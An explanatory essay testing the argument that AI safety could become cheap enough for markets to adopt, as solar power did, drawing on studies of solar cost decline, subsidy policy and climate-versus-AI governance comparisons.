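# Climate change and cheap solar power as models for resolving AI risk

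## What is the comparison between climate change and AI risk, and what does it claim?

Writers on artificial intelligence often compare its dangers with climate change. Both problems cross borders, both are side effects of things people want (energy in one case, capable machines in the other), and in both the people who cause the danger bear only a small share of it. Most who make the comparison want political lessons about how the climate movement built public support, won regulation and negotiated treaties, and what advocates of AI safety could copy or avoid. A smaller number think the world is solving climate change without having won the political fight, because solar panels became so cheap that people buy them to save money. They hope AI safety can succeed in the same way.

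This solar argument comes largely from comment threads on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The essay *Building technology to drive AI governance* gives cheap wind and solar power as one example of technology changing what firms and governments do. A commenter replied that, because of cheap clean energy, "you didn't need political will anymore" by the 2010s. The commenter hoped that "boring technical work" on AI would lower costs until markets alone rewarded at least large parts of what safety advocates ask for, even if the public debate "degenerates into a politicized mess". This would happen through Wright's law, the observed pattern that a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

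An earlier LessWrong exchange, *climate change issue worked out with polarization involved*, contains the same idea but includes a condition. One participant said that climate change had proved far easier to solve than people feared, without much government intervention, and thought AI had a reasonable chance of going the same way. But the participant added that if no method of making AI safe is cheap enough to spread without large government support, then polarisation, the sorting of opinion along party lines, "matters far more here". Both comments set aside animal welfare.

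The argument treats safety as a technical fix, a technology that reduces a social problem without first changing people's motives or institutions. The original comment hedges this claim in ways that are easy to miss. "Once the 2010s had arrived" leaves open who paid for solar power before then, and "large parts" of the safety agenda implies that markets would not reward the rest. Only the claim without these hedges would justify safety advocates in giving up on politics, and it needs five premises. Each premise is followed by the question that tests it.

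1. Solar power became cheap, and did so without political support, meaning public money, law or regulation used on purpose to bring a technology about or to get it adopted. *Did solar power become cheap without political support?*
2. Cheap solar power cuts emissions even where governments do nothing to help it. *Is cheap solar power now cutting emissions where politics does not support it?*
3. AI safety can become cheap in the same way. *What would be the AI equivalent of a solar panel, and could anyone tell that it works?*
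4. Developers would adopt cheap safety of their own accord, and that would be enough. *When has a technical fix been enough for a global problem? Will safe AI become cheaper than unsafe AI, and would that lower the risk? Does it help if only some developers adopt the fix?*
5. There is time for all this before the worst harms arrive. *Does AI move too fast for the solar route?*

A further question, *Does it matter if AI safety becomes a partisan issue, as climate change did?*, tests the conclusion that we don't need to prevent political failure.

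Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all five together about a 33% chance. But some premises matter more to the argument than others. If governments did pay for much of the fall in solar prices, the argument's lesson about political will would no longer hold, but much of its hope would survive, because governments could also pay to make AI safety cheap and leave the rest to the market. It would be worse if safety technology arrived too late or the most reckless developer ignored it, and nothing in the history of solar panels would fix either problem.

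### Carbon, externalities and two ways for AI to go wrong

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so it accumulates, and warming roughly follows total human emissions since industrialisation rather than emissions in any one year. Halving yearly emissions therefore slows warming, but warming stops only when net emissions get close to zero. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. This supports the solar argument, because a clean technology that spreads late and unevenly still prevents the damage that the fuel it displaced would have done.

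Economists call the root of the problem an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. The owner of a coal plant pays for the coal and sells the electricity, but the damage from the carbon dioxide spreads to everybody, including people not yet born. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, lists climate change and pandemics among the global externalities that require countries to cooperate on regulation. The textbook remedy is a tax or a rule that makes polluters bear the cost. With cheap solar power, polluters never pay for the damage but switch anyway because the clean option costs less. This can work without a majority in parliament, but only where the clean option is cheaper than the dirty one.

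AI development has the same kind of externality. A frontier developer, one of the few organisations that train the most capable AI models, collects the revenue from a powerful system but would bear only a small fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. Competition makes this worse. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* discussed the pressures on AI companies alongside climate change, traffic jams and overfishing as collective action problems, in which each participant gains by not holding back even though everyone would be better off if all held back.

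*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warns of widespread damage to society, malicious use of AI, and a permanent loss of human control over autonomous systems. Fear of losing control motivates most work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user wants to do harm, for instance by building a weapon. A remedy for misalignment may do little against misuse, and could even give a malicious user a more reliable tool. The solar argument therefore needs either a cheap fix for each problem or a fairly modest claim about what it would solve.

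### Technology in place of politics, or ahead of it

Researchers have systematically compared AI with other global risks for some time. GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, by Seth Baum and three co-authors, compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Wiener and Rowell's *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (2025) draws its lessons from climate change policy. Steve Newman's essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, from the spring of 2023, comes closest to the solar argument but then departs from it. Newman co-founded the startup that became Google Docs and, according to his *About This Blog* page, also writes a blog about climate change.

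Much of Newman's list of similarities could be used to support the solar argument. In both cases, many different harms have a single cause, which is the level of greenhouse gases for the climate and increased capability for AI. Many separate activities contribute to each cause. Transport, rice farming and cement add greenhouse gases, while bigger budgets, better training techniques and custom chips increase AI capability. The remedies that first came to mind were painful (use far less energy, stop building advanced models), and better technology may ease the pain. Newman also noted that solar panels in 1975 cost about 400 times as much as when he was writing.

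He concluded from this that technical achievements make policy achievements possible. No public would have accepted a mandate to switch to the clean technologies of the 1970s, because they cost too much and performed too poorly. Once they improved, governments could and did pass such mandates. His example for AI was watermarking, which legislators could require only if there were a robust way to mark AI-generated content. He also credited decades of patient advocacy with bringing about the Inflation Reduction Act, the American law whose spending on greenhouse gas reduction he put at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. On this account, cheap technology makes political will more effective but does not replace it.

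Newman also thought politics still mattered because polluters often pass up measures that would save them money, such as better insulation, because of ignorance, caution or inconvenience. A price advantage is therefore often not enough without a mandate. He suspected the same was true of AI safety, which counts against the premise that developers would adopt cheap safety measures unprompted. His argument has some force, but it may be weaker for AI, where a handful of highly skilled companies make the main decisions, than for pollution, where millions of landlords and factory managers do.

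One reader's reply to Newman sounds much more like the solar argument. The reader wrote that whatever climate policy had achieved came from "some nameless bureaucrat signing off on a subsidy" for solar panels, after which the free market took over, and that nearly everything involving visible politics had done harm. The reader is favoring quiet politics over visible politics. A subsidy is public money spent to get a technology adopted, so it counts as political support under the definition above, and anyone who agrees with the reader has given up the first premise.

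Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, goes further and suspects that both fields already have technical solutions but lack the political will to use them. The evidence for AI is a remark by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Five years earlier, Shlegeris had expected misalignment to need some deep new insight; now he thought that doing about forty known things, none of which seemed that hard, would probably remove much of the problem. If that is right, the waiting that the solar argument calls for is unnecessary. A defender could answer that known remedies go unused because they are still too expensive or too slow for developers facing competition, and that making them cheaper or faster would get them applied. One researcher's impression cannot settle this, but it helps distinguish whether a remedy exists from whether applying it is worthwhile,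 a distinction the analogy with solar tends to blur.

Newman wrote that many clean technologies now beat polluting ones on economic merit alone, which wins over people who don't care about the climate. But he thought "we're unlikely to reach a point" where safe AI is economically superior to unsafe AI, and that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons might be a better model. He gave no argument for this doubt, though one follows from his own picture of a single channel. Nobody who buys electricity wants the carbon dioxide, so a solar panel can deliver everything the customer is paying for without the harm. AI customers pay for capability, which is also the channel through which the harms come.

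The obvious reply is that a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product, so developers already have a commercial reason to fix it. The dispute is over the so-called alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with an unsafe one. Newman in effect doubts that this tax will fall to zero. The strong form of the solar argument requires it to fall below zero, at least for the kinds of safety that matter most.

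### Which problem is harder

A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, described AI as "climate change on steroids". It argues that AI, like climate change, poses a global, though perhaps small, risk to human existence, and that the damage could be irreversible. But the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts describe catastrophes within the next several years. The article also draws on an argument about insurance that the economist Martin Weitzman made in 2014. He reasoned that the harm from climate change was uncertain enough, and might be catastrophic enough, to justify strong policy even if catastrophe was unlikely. The article applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that work on reducing the risk must begin at once.

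The article's practical lessons concern government and its dealings with industry. It argues that legislators should write guardrails with the industry and not leave decisions about dangerous releases to executives. Companies that build data centres should consult the towns that host them and leave them better off, as the more successful wind and solar developers learned to do. By one count, local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment in the United States. A permanent public fund could hold part of the profits from AI, as Alaska and Norway do with oil, and planning for displaced workers should begin before the job losses. The article also treats it as a warning that the United States does not use good climate policies, such as carbon prices, at the federal level. Someone who accepts the solar argument would respond that emissions can fall without those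 policies.

The comparisons disagree about how many people have to cooperate. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, says that climate change has billions of emitters, whereas AI has a handful of leading laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter", which might make it more tractable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says AI is harder to govern, partly because its actors are more diverse, its development is faster and its competitive stakes are more immediate. The two may be counting different people. Few organisations can train a frontier model, so the small number looks right for now if the risk is losing control of the most advanced systems. Far more can obtain a capable model and misuse it. The campaigner's essay also quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, who warn that controlling which systems exist and how they spread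 becomes less feasible as developers multiply. They urge societies to prepare to absorb some of the harm as well.

*Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2025) is the most orderly attempt at a ranking. It compares the two risks on eight attributes that affect how they can be governed: scientific certainty, spatiality, temporality, linearity, path dependence, accountability, capacity to address the problem, and the costs involved. The table sorts the contrasts drawn by other writers under Ojanen's headings. Only the row on path dependence contains a finding of Ojanen's own.

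| Attribute | Climate change | AI risk | Who draws the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | Warming is objectively measurable | Capabilities, and especially risks, are not | Newman |
| Spatiality (where harm falls) | Worldwide | Worldwide | Resources |
| Temporality (when harm falls) | Greatest risks decades or centuries away | Catastrophe possible within several years | Resources |
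| Linearity (whether harm grows in step with its cause) | Each tenth of a degree makes matters somewhat worse | True of spam, job loss and crime; escape from human control would be a threshold | Newman |
| Path dependence (how far early events bind later ones) | Tipping points could lock in damage | Misaligned advanced systems could do so | Ojanen |
| Accountability | Billions of emitters | A handful of laboratories | *Notes from the other existential risk* |
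| Capacity to address | Many clean technologies win on price | Safe systems unlikely to win on price | Newman |
| Costs involved | Many trillions of dollars, mostly in place of other energy spending | Trivial by comparison | Newman |

Newman corrects the last row in a footnote, noting that "trivial" leaves out the opportunities lost by not rushing ahead with unsafe systems. For a company in a race, that is probably the largest cost, much larger than safety researchers' salaries. The row on linearity matters more to the solar argument than it may appear to. A partial, gradual remedy reduces harm that grows step by step, as with carbon, but if the harm comes from crossing a threshold, a remedy that arrives afterward is too late.

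Ojanen tentatively concludes that climate change might be the more challenging long-term problem, because it brings a more evident conflict between generations. Cutting emissions requires people alive today to make sacrifices that largely benefit their descendants, who have no vote. If the dangers of AI are close, precautions would protect the same people who make sacrifices for them. This is compatible with the phrase about steroids, because Ojanen is asking how hard it is to get institutions to act for the long term, while the article in Resources is about how bad things could get and how soon. Ojanen, too, warns of irreversible lock-in in the extreme cases of both problems, and concludes that they call for precautionary measures, meaning action before the evidence is complete.

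The short horizon in these comparisons poses two problems for the solar argument. Political will should be easier to find for a danger that threatens today's voters than it was for climate change, so there is less need for a technology that doesn't depend on it. There is also less time for production to double repeatedly while prices fall.

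## Did solar power become cheap without political support?

Solar power did not become cheap without political support. Competing private firms did much to lower its cost, but governments paid for a good deal of the research and, for years, created most of the market in which those firms competed. Two detailed studies attribute roughly half of the fall in cost, or somewhat more, to public policy. Both estimates are less certain than they look, and even if they are right, part of the case for markets still holds.

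### Wright's law

A solar panel, or module, consists of connected cells that turn light into electricity, and the industry reckons its cost per watt of capacity. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the typical cost of making one at $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. Wright's law describes declines of this kind with one formula:

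C(x) = C₀ (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production (everything the industry has ever made), C(x) is the unit cost at that point, and C₀ and x₀ are the initial cost and cumulative production. The exponent b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) traces the relationship to Wright's 1936 work on aeroplane production. For solar modules the learning rate has been about 20% since the 1970s, which makes b about 0.32.

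Between 1980 and 2012 the cost per watt fell by a factor of about 27. If each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, that drop requires about 15 doublings (ln 27 / ln 1.25). Roughly nine of them came before 2001 and six in the eleven years after.

Each doubling of cumulative production takes as many panels as the world has made up to then. The quantity doubles while the price drops by a fifth, so each doubling costs buyers 1.6 times as much as the one before, and the fifteenth costs about 720 times as much as the first. Early on, a modest programme can therefore greatly reduce a technology's price. Later doublings cost far more, and until panels can compete on price, someone has to buy them for another reason.

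All this assumes that higher production lowers costs, which the curve alone cannot establish. Lower costs also raise production, because cheaper panels sell better. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions another possibility, that high production may be a sign of potential profit, which attracts the effort that lowers costs.

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially, Wright's law will fit the data even if production doesn't cause the fall in cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that cumulative production usually does grow at a fairly steady exponential rate, so Wright's law gives forecasts similar to those of a simple rule that costs fall every year. If solar costs would have fallen over time anyway, subsidies achieved very little and political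 support didn't matter. Testing this requires looking at who bought the panels and what made them cheaper.

### Who bought panels when they were a bad deal?

The standard history comes from Gregory Nemet, a professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and author of *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, he says the United States created the technology, then Germany created the market, and then China brought down the cost, with Japan and Australia in supporting roles.

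Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, worked on solar cells because it needed power for equipment in remote places. The first commercial cell followed in 1958. Nemet thinks not much happened for the next fifteen years. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 led President Nixon to launch Project Independence, a programme to end American reliance on foreign oil. Most of its money went to nuclear power and synthetic fuels. Solar got less than 1%, but that was enough to transform a field of a few dozen people. After Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, the government cut the solar budget by 90%. Many researchers stayed in the field anyway, which Nemet thinks was crucial.

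Japan had lost its oil supply too and had started its own research programme. Its electronics companies also used solar cells, without subsidy, in calculators, watches and toys. These products were so cheap that the cells had to cost almost nothing, which gave companies like Sharp and Sanyo a reason to learn to make them cheaply. This is the best example in solar power's history of the market lowering costs by itself, but the quantities were small. In the mid-1990s the Japanese government began to pay half the price of rooftop systems, with the share set to fall to zero over ten years, and about 200,000 households took up the offer. At one or two kilowatts per roof, they bought as much capacity as at least 200 million calculators.

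Germany's Renewable Energy Law of 2000 supported solar power on a much larger scale. Its main instrument was a feed-in tariff, a legal guarantee of a set price for renewable electricity. Anyone who installed panels got a price well above the market rate for twenty years. People who installed them a year later got a lower price, an idea the Germans took from Japan. The long contracts came from a Californian scheme for wind power in the 1980s. With so little risk, people could borrow at about 2% to buy panels, and the German market quadrupled in the first year. Nemet's interviewer put the eventual cost at more than $200 billion in today's money. Households paid it through their electricity bills. The law's sponsors exempted energy-intensive industry, which might otherwise have blocked it.

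Entrepreneurs began the last stage. Around 2001, a Chinese-born researcher from the University of New South Wales, whose solar laboratory held world records for efficiency, returned to China and raised $5 million for a small factory in Wuxi. The factory sold to Germans, who could collect a feed-in tariff. Chinese solar firms then raised hundreds of millions of dollars on the New York Stock Exchange, bought equipment from Europe and America, and built ever larger production lines. Nemet stresses that China's central government had no plan for this and took little interest until the financial crisis of 2008, when other countries cut their subsidies. The government then made $30–40 billion of funding available to keep the companies in business, and soon created its own feed-in tariff.

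China's solar industry had government support in its early years, even though Beijing showed little interest in it. Nahm (2023) argues that investment by local and provincial governments in manufacturing capacity was the main force behind the industry's rise as an exporter.

Nemet dates cheap solar power to about 2018, when long-term contracts for solar electricity began to undercut fossil fuels without subsidy. That is most of a decade later than the LessWrong commenter's date, "once the 2010s had arrived", and China rescued the solar industry at the start of the 2010s.

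### What made the panels cheaper?

A history of this kind shows that governments were present at every stage, but it can't show how much difference they made. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik approached that question from inside the panel. They began with an accounting identity, which in simplified form is:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs, per panel) / (watts per panel × yield)

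Yield is the share of output that isn't faulty. Silicon cost depends on how much silicon a panel uses and the price of silicon. Factory costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. They fall by about 46% when plant size increases tenfold. The researchers then filled in the equation with values from three different years.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
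| Share of sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Thickness of the silicon (millimetres) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Price of silicon per kilogram (2015 dollars) | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Output of a typical factory per year (megawatts) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

Dividing the credit among the variables is hard because they multiply each other. Better efficiency saves more money on an expensive panel than on a cheap one, so its share depends on which change is counted first. Kavlak and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the logarithm of each variable's change and weighting it by a representative value of the cost it affected over the period. The contributions then add up to the total. By this method, the rise in efficiency from 8% to 13% accounts for about $6 of the $25 fall in cost between 1980 and 2001.

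No single breakthrough dominates the decline over the whole period. Higher efficiency accounts for 23% of it, cheaper materials other than silicon 21%, cheaper silicon 16%, using less silicon 14%, larger wafers (the slices of silicon from which cells are made) 11%, larger factories 11% and better yield 7%. After 2001, factory size is the largest cause, at 36%.

The researchers then sorted these improvements by the kind of activity that produced them. They counted an improvement as research and development if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, as economies of scale if it came from bigger plants or bulk buying, and as learning by doing if it came from repeating routine work. Research and development accounts for 59% of the cost decline, economies of scale for 22% and learning by doing for only 7%. The "learning rate" in Wright's law is therefore a rather misleading name,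 at least for solar panels, because most of the improvement didn't come from workers and managers getting better with practice.

They use these shares to estimate that policies that enlarged the market, such as feed-in tariffs, account for about 60% of the fall in cost. They credit those policies with all of scale and learning, and with half of research because private firms did about half of the spending. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would be about a third. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* attributes a further 30% or so to government-funded research, which would leave very little of the fall that governments did not bring about.

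That last conclusion goes further than the evidence. The decomposition of costs is solid engineering, but the conclusion rests on an assumption that policy caused private firms to build bigger factories. The method doesn't compare the real world with one that had no subsidies, and the total attributed to policy includes the work of firms that were making cells for calculators.

The assumption is also much more plausible after 2001 than before. About 89% of the fall in dollars per watt happened before 2001, so the 60% figure mostly describes that period. Applying the same arithmetic to each period separately attributes about 57% of the decline before 2001 to policy, and 75% of the decline after. The 57% figure is probably too high, because large subsidised markets hardly existed until the Japanese programme of the mid-1990s. The 75% figure fits the history well, since factories grew from 13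 to 1,000 megawatts a year while Germany, Spain, California and others were paying people to buy solar panels.

### What would China's solar industry have done without subsidies?

*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) has a comparison group, which the earlier study lacks. Chinese city governments have a lot of freedom in economic policy, and officials who deliver growth get promoted. From 2007, some of these governments began to subsidise solar power with tax breaks, cheap land, cheap loans and direct payments. The economists read every Chinese regulation on solar power they could find and identified 78 city subsidies. By 2020, 43 of 358 cities had adopted at least one.

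Simply comparing the 43 cities with the rest would be misleading, because a city that already has a promising solar industry may be more likely to subsidise it. The study therefore uses a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. It compares each group of cities that adopted subsidies in a given year with a weighted average of cities that never did, choosing the weights so that the solar industries in both had developed along similar paths beforehand. The estimated effect of the subsidies is how far the two diverge afterwards.

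Patenting by solar firms rose by 64%, from about 13 to 21.5 patents a year in an average city. The number of firms grew by about a fifth, and revenues, production capacity and exports also rose. The effect on patents lasted at least thirteen years. It also held when the economists weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, which answers the concern that firms were filing worthless patents to please officials. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledged in conference slides from July 2026 that trends in some outcomes had differed mildly before the subsidies began, which leaves some doubt about the comparison.

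Subsidies for production and research had large effects, while subsidies for installing panels had no clear effect on the local industry. A household that gets money for a rooftop system can buy panels made in another city or country, as the Germans did, so the benefit goes to manufacturers elsewhere. The lack of a clear local effect is therefore not evidence against feed-in tariffs.

The cities that gained may only have taken business from their neighbours, in which case the country as a whole gained nothing. To account for this, the economists built a model of the Chinese economy in which firms decide whether to enter the market, what to produce and whether to innovate, and in which knowledge spreads from one city to another. They tuned it to reproduce the effects they had measured and then ran it without subsidies. In the model, Chinese policy explains 45% of the growth in innovation,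 38% of the growth in revenue and 50% of the fall in prices.

The last figure is the most widely repeated. In a summary for general readers, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues wrote that local policies explain about half of the global price decline since 2004, although the conclusion of the full paper gives almost two-fifths. In their model, prices fall by 50% between 2006 and 2020 with subsidies and by 25% without them. Actual prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, so the estimate of half applies only to the part of the decline that the model reproduces.

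The model's result also means that subsidies made panels a third cheaper than they would otherwise have been. If the same were true of the real price, it would have fallen by about 86% without the subsidies instead of 91%. That difference sounds much smaller than half of the decline, but it may well understate the effect of policy, because whatever the model leaves out could also have depended on policy.

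More importantly for the solar argument, the model's scenario without subsidies still includes political support. It removes the Chinese city subsidies but leaves foreign demand unchanged, and a good part of that demand existed because Germany, Spain and other governments were paying for it. The 25% fall that remains therefore doesn't show what markets would have done alone, and neither study measures that. The studies also cover different periods and policies, so their percentages can't be added together meaningfully.

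### How much would have happened anyway?

The strongest evidence that the market, rather than political support, made solar power cheap comes from the computer industry. Solar cells and computer chips are both made of purified silicon, and before 2000 chipmakers used more than 80% of the world's supply. Solar firms relied on wafers that chipmakers had rejected. They also adopted methods for growing and slicing silicon crystals that had been developed for reasons unrelated to the climate. However, Kavlak and colleagues estimated that developments outside the solar industry contributed at most 23% of the cost decline.

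Even that may not be an upper limit, since it counts only three variables in the cost equation. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, later examined the individual inventions behind solar power and found that it had benefited from an "ecosystem" of advancing industries. They list 81 innovations, pv magazine reports, including some from glassmaking, metallurgy and oil drilling. Because solar power could borrow technology from the chip industry, it would have become somewhat cheaper under any government. But borrowing also took money and effort. Klemun attributed solar power's ability to absorb these inventions to good timing, physical compatibility and "supportive policies".

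Nemet considers the fifteen years after Reagan's cuts largely wasted, yet the cost of a panel fell by 86% between 1980 and 2001. Someone who believes in markets could fairly ask how much political support was needed if costs fell that far while support was weak. However, cost data are available for only three individual years, so we can't tell how much of the decline came before the Japanese subsidies began. Support was also weak mainly in the United States, while Japan and Germany kept funding research throughout, at lower but steadier levels.

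A defender of the solar argument could still argue that politics only changed the date, and that private demand would eventually have lowered the price of solar power just as far, starting with calculators, then remote telephone masts, then sunny places with expensive electricity. That may be true, but it can't be tested. The model of the Chinese industry does allow a rough estimate of the time involved. At a 20% learning rate, cutting the price by a third takes a little under two doublings of installed capacity, and between 2004 and 2019 the world's installed solar capacity doubled about every two years. The Chinese city subsidies would then have brought the lower price forward by roughly four years.

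But the two-year doublings happened in a heavily subsidised market. Without the German and Japanese programmes, each doubling would have taken longer, and the delays would have added up. Nemet thinks better policy could have made solar power cheap fifteen or twenty years sooner, in time for China's great expansion, which ran largely on coal. The timing affects the outcome because damage from climate change accumulates.

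### No treaty, but a good deal of politics

Solar panels became cheap without a global agreement. A handful of governments brought the price down, one after another, mostly for reasons of their own. The United States and Japan wanted to stop depending on foreign oil, and Chinese city governments wanted factories and exports. Germany came closest to acting for the climate, but the movement behind its renewable energy law was driven in large part by dislike of the big electricity companies and by opposition to nuclear power, particularly after fallout from Chernobyl reached Germany in 1986.

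Acting alone also seems to have paid off for China. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that each dollar of Chinese solar subsidy brought China $1.65 in benefits, before counting any benefit to the climate. This is an exception to the usual collective action problem, because China had reason to act even if it cared nothing for the rest of the world, which got cheap panels as well. How the subsidies affected solar firms in other countries is still an open question, which the economists have left for later work.

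The process was also hard to stop because it had several sponsors. When one government lost interest, another was usually buying. None of these governments needed a national consensus. The German law depended on the Greens, a committed minority that had just entered a coalition government with the Social Democrats, and on people in both parties who had a draft ready when the chance came.

All of this was political support, however, in the form of public research budgets, rebates, a guaranteed price written into law, cheap land and state-backed loans. The reader who told Steve Newman that climate policy's successes came from a nameless bureaucrat signing off on a subsidy has a point about Wuxi, where the important decisions attracted little attention, but not about Germany. Germany's feed-in tariff came out of some thirty years of protest and party-building, an election and an open bargain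 over who would pay. Without it, the Chinese factories would have lacked their first big customer. Visible politics also did harm, most obviously in Washington in 1981, so it matters who wins.

To fit the history, the first premise has to change from "solar power became cheap without political support" to something like "a few governments, acting out of self-interest and without a treaty, can make a technology cheap for everyone". This would still be good news for AI safety, because persuading a few governments is easier than persuading all of them. But the self-interest came from a particular feature of solar panels. A city that subsidised them got an industry that could sell panels abroad, to customers who wanted electricity and could see on a meter that they were getting it.

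## Is cheap solar power now cutting emissions where politics does not support it?

Buyers in any country that lets in cheap solar panels can now benefit from the fall in their price, regardless of who paid for it. The solar argument's second premise, that cheap panels are enough to cut emissions even where governments do nothing to help, is partly true. Solar power keeps emissions below what they would otherwise be, and in some places people buy it for its price while their governments are indifferent or hostile to it. But most of the growth in solar power is in countries whose governments promote it, and global emissions have levelled off without starting a lasting decline.

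### A forecast without new policies

The strongest evidence for the premise is a 2023 simulation that used E3ME-FTT, a computer model of the world's economy and energy use. In the simulation, solar power came to dominate the world's electricity by mid-century even with no further energy policies. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, had recently projected that solar would supply only 20% of electricity by 2050.

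The model divides the world into 70 regions, in which 24 ways of generating electricity compete for investment. It first calculates each technology's levelised cost, meaning all the costs of a plant over its lifetime divided by all the electricity it will produce. Solar and wind carry an extra charge for storage. Investors then compare technologies in pairs and mostly choose the cheaper one. What they build lowers that technology's cost everywhere, by Wright's law, and the next round starts from the new costs. In simplified form, the rule for market shares is:

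change in Sᵢ ∝ Σⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ (Fᵢⱼ − Fⱼᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the market share of technology i, and Fᵢⱼ is the fraction of investors who prefer i to j. Ecologists use equations of this kind for species that compete for the same territory. The formula multiplies by Sᵢ because few firms are set up to build a technology with a tiny share, so such a technology grows slowly however cheap it is. Growth speeds up as the share rises, then slows as rivals disappear.

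The modellers reran the simulation many times with different fuel prices, interest rates, panel lifetimes and learning rates. Solar supplied more than half of all electricity in 2050 in 72% of the runs. Faster learning made little difference, because solar already cost so much less than the alternatives. Slow grids made a large difference, and cheaper panels do not speed up the construction of power lines. If connecting a solar plant takes twice as long, the median solar share in 2050 drops by 16 percentage points. Each round of building then takes longer, which delays the next fall in cost, and the coal and gas plants that investors build in the meantime run for decades.

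The simulation assumes "no further policy" but still includes the effects of existing policies. It keeps the European Union's carbon market and reflects other policies indirectly, through a correction to each technology's cost that the modellers chose so that recent trends in each country would continue. If a subsidy was driving a country's solar growth, the correction carries that growth forward. The simulation therefore can't show what would happen if governments withdrew existing support.

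### What has happened to the four barriers

*Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the British energy think tank Ember, reports that solar generation rose from 1,333 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2022 to 2,778 TWh in 2025. World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh, according to Argus Media, so solar supplied about 8.7% of it. Solar has been doubling about every three years, and if demand keeps growing at last year's 2.8%, it has to double only about every seven years to supply half of all electricity in 2050.

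The modellers named four barriers that could prove their forecast wrong, and the record on these is more mixed. The most immediate is the grid, because a power system that depends mostly on solar is vulnerable to "dark doldrums", periods with little sun or wind. With twelve hours of battery storage, the share of solar that best matches supply to demand ranges from 10% to 70%, depending on the place. A market won't necessarily reach that mix, so solar could displace the wind power needed to complement it and then limit its own growth.

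Batteries have improved faster than almost anyone expected. Ember reports that their cost fell by 20% in 2024 and by another 45% in 2025, and that the batteries installed worldwide in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours. In Chile and Australia the figure was over 50%. Grid connections have not kept up. The Energy Transitions Commission, an international coalition of energy and industry leaders, reports that roughly 2,300 gigawatts (GW) of projects are waiting to join the grid in the United States. That is more than three times the solar capacity the world added in 2025, although developers will drop many of these projects. In China, nearly 10% of wind and solar output went unused in the first half of 2026 because the grid could not take it.

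Finance is the second barrier. A solar farm has no fuel bill, so nearly all its cost comes at the start and the interest rate matters a lot. The simulation used rates from 7.5% in the safest rich countries to 12.5% in the riskiest poor ones. On a thirty-year loan, the higher rate raises the yearly payment by about half, which can cancel out several years of falling panel prices. This difference in rates may help explain why deployment is so uneven. China accounted for more than half of the growth in solar power in 2025, and the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that India installs renewable energy at a tenth of China's rate.

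The remaining barriers are supply chains and resistance from declining industries. Factories can now make more panels than the world installs, but opening a new mine takes more than sixteen years on average, and a few countries dominate the supply of several important minerals. Up to 13 million people work in fossil fuels and the industries that depend on them, often in towns with little other employment, so governments have reason to protect these jobs. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) found in *New report highlights five reasons for hope in the climate fight* (2026) that renewables and some other technologies may be close to tipping points, but that these "are not guaranteed".

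### Buying on price in Pakistan and Texas

Pakistan comes closest to a solar boom that the government did not plan. In 2024 it imported about 17 GW of panels, roughly twice as much as the year before. Grid electricity had become unreliable and expensive, partly because the state had promised power plants fixed payments whether or not anyone needed their output. Chinese factories were selling panels very cheaply, and households, farms and textile mills bought them to save money.

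Policy still played some part. A rule called net metering let owners sell surplus power to the grid at a generous rate, and imported panels were free of sales tax until 2025. But the government introduced that tax, and moved to pay less for surplus power, because solar was growing faster than it wanted. When some customers buy less from the grid, the others have to cover more of its fixed costs. Their bills rise, which gives them a reason to buy panels too and hurts those who can't afford them.

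The carbon savings are harder to estimate. Solar panels cut emissions when they replace diesel generators or gas-fired grid power. Powering an irrigation pump that a farmer previously could not afford to run helps the farmer but does not reduce emissions. Pakistan has since put off deliveries of liquefied natural gas that it had contracted to buy, so at least some of the solar power replaced fuel.

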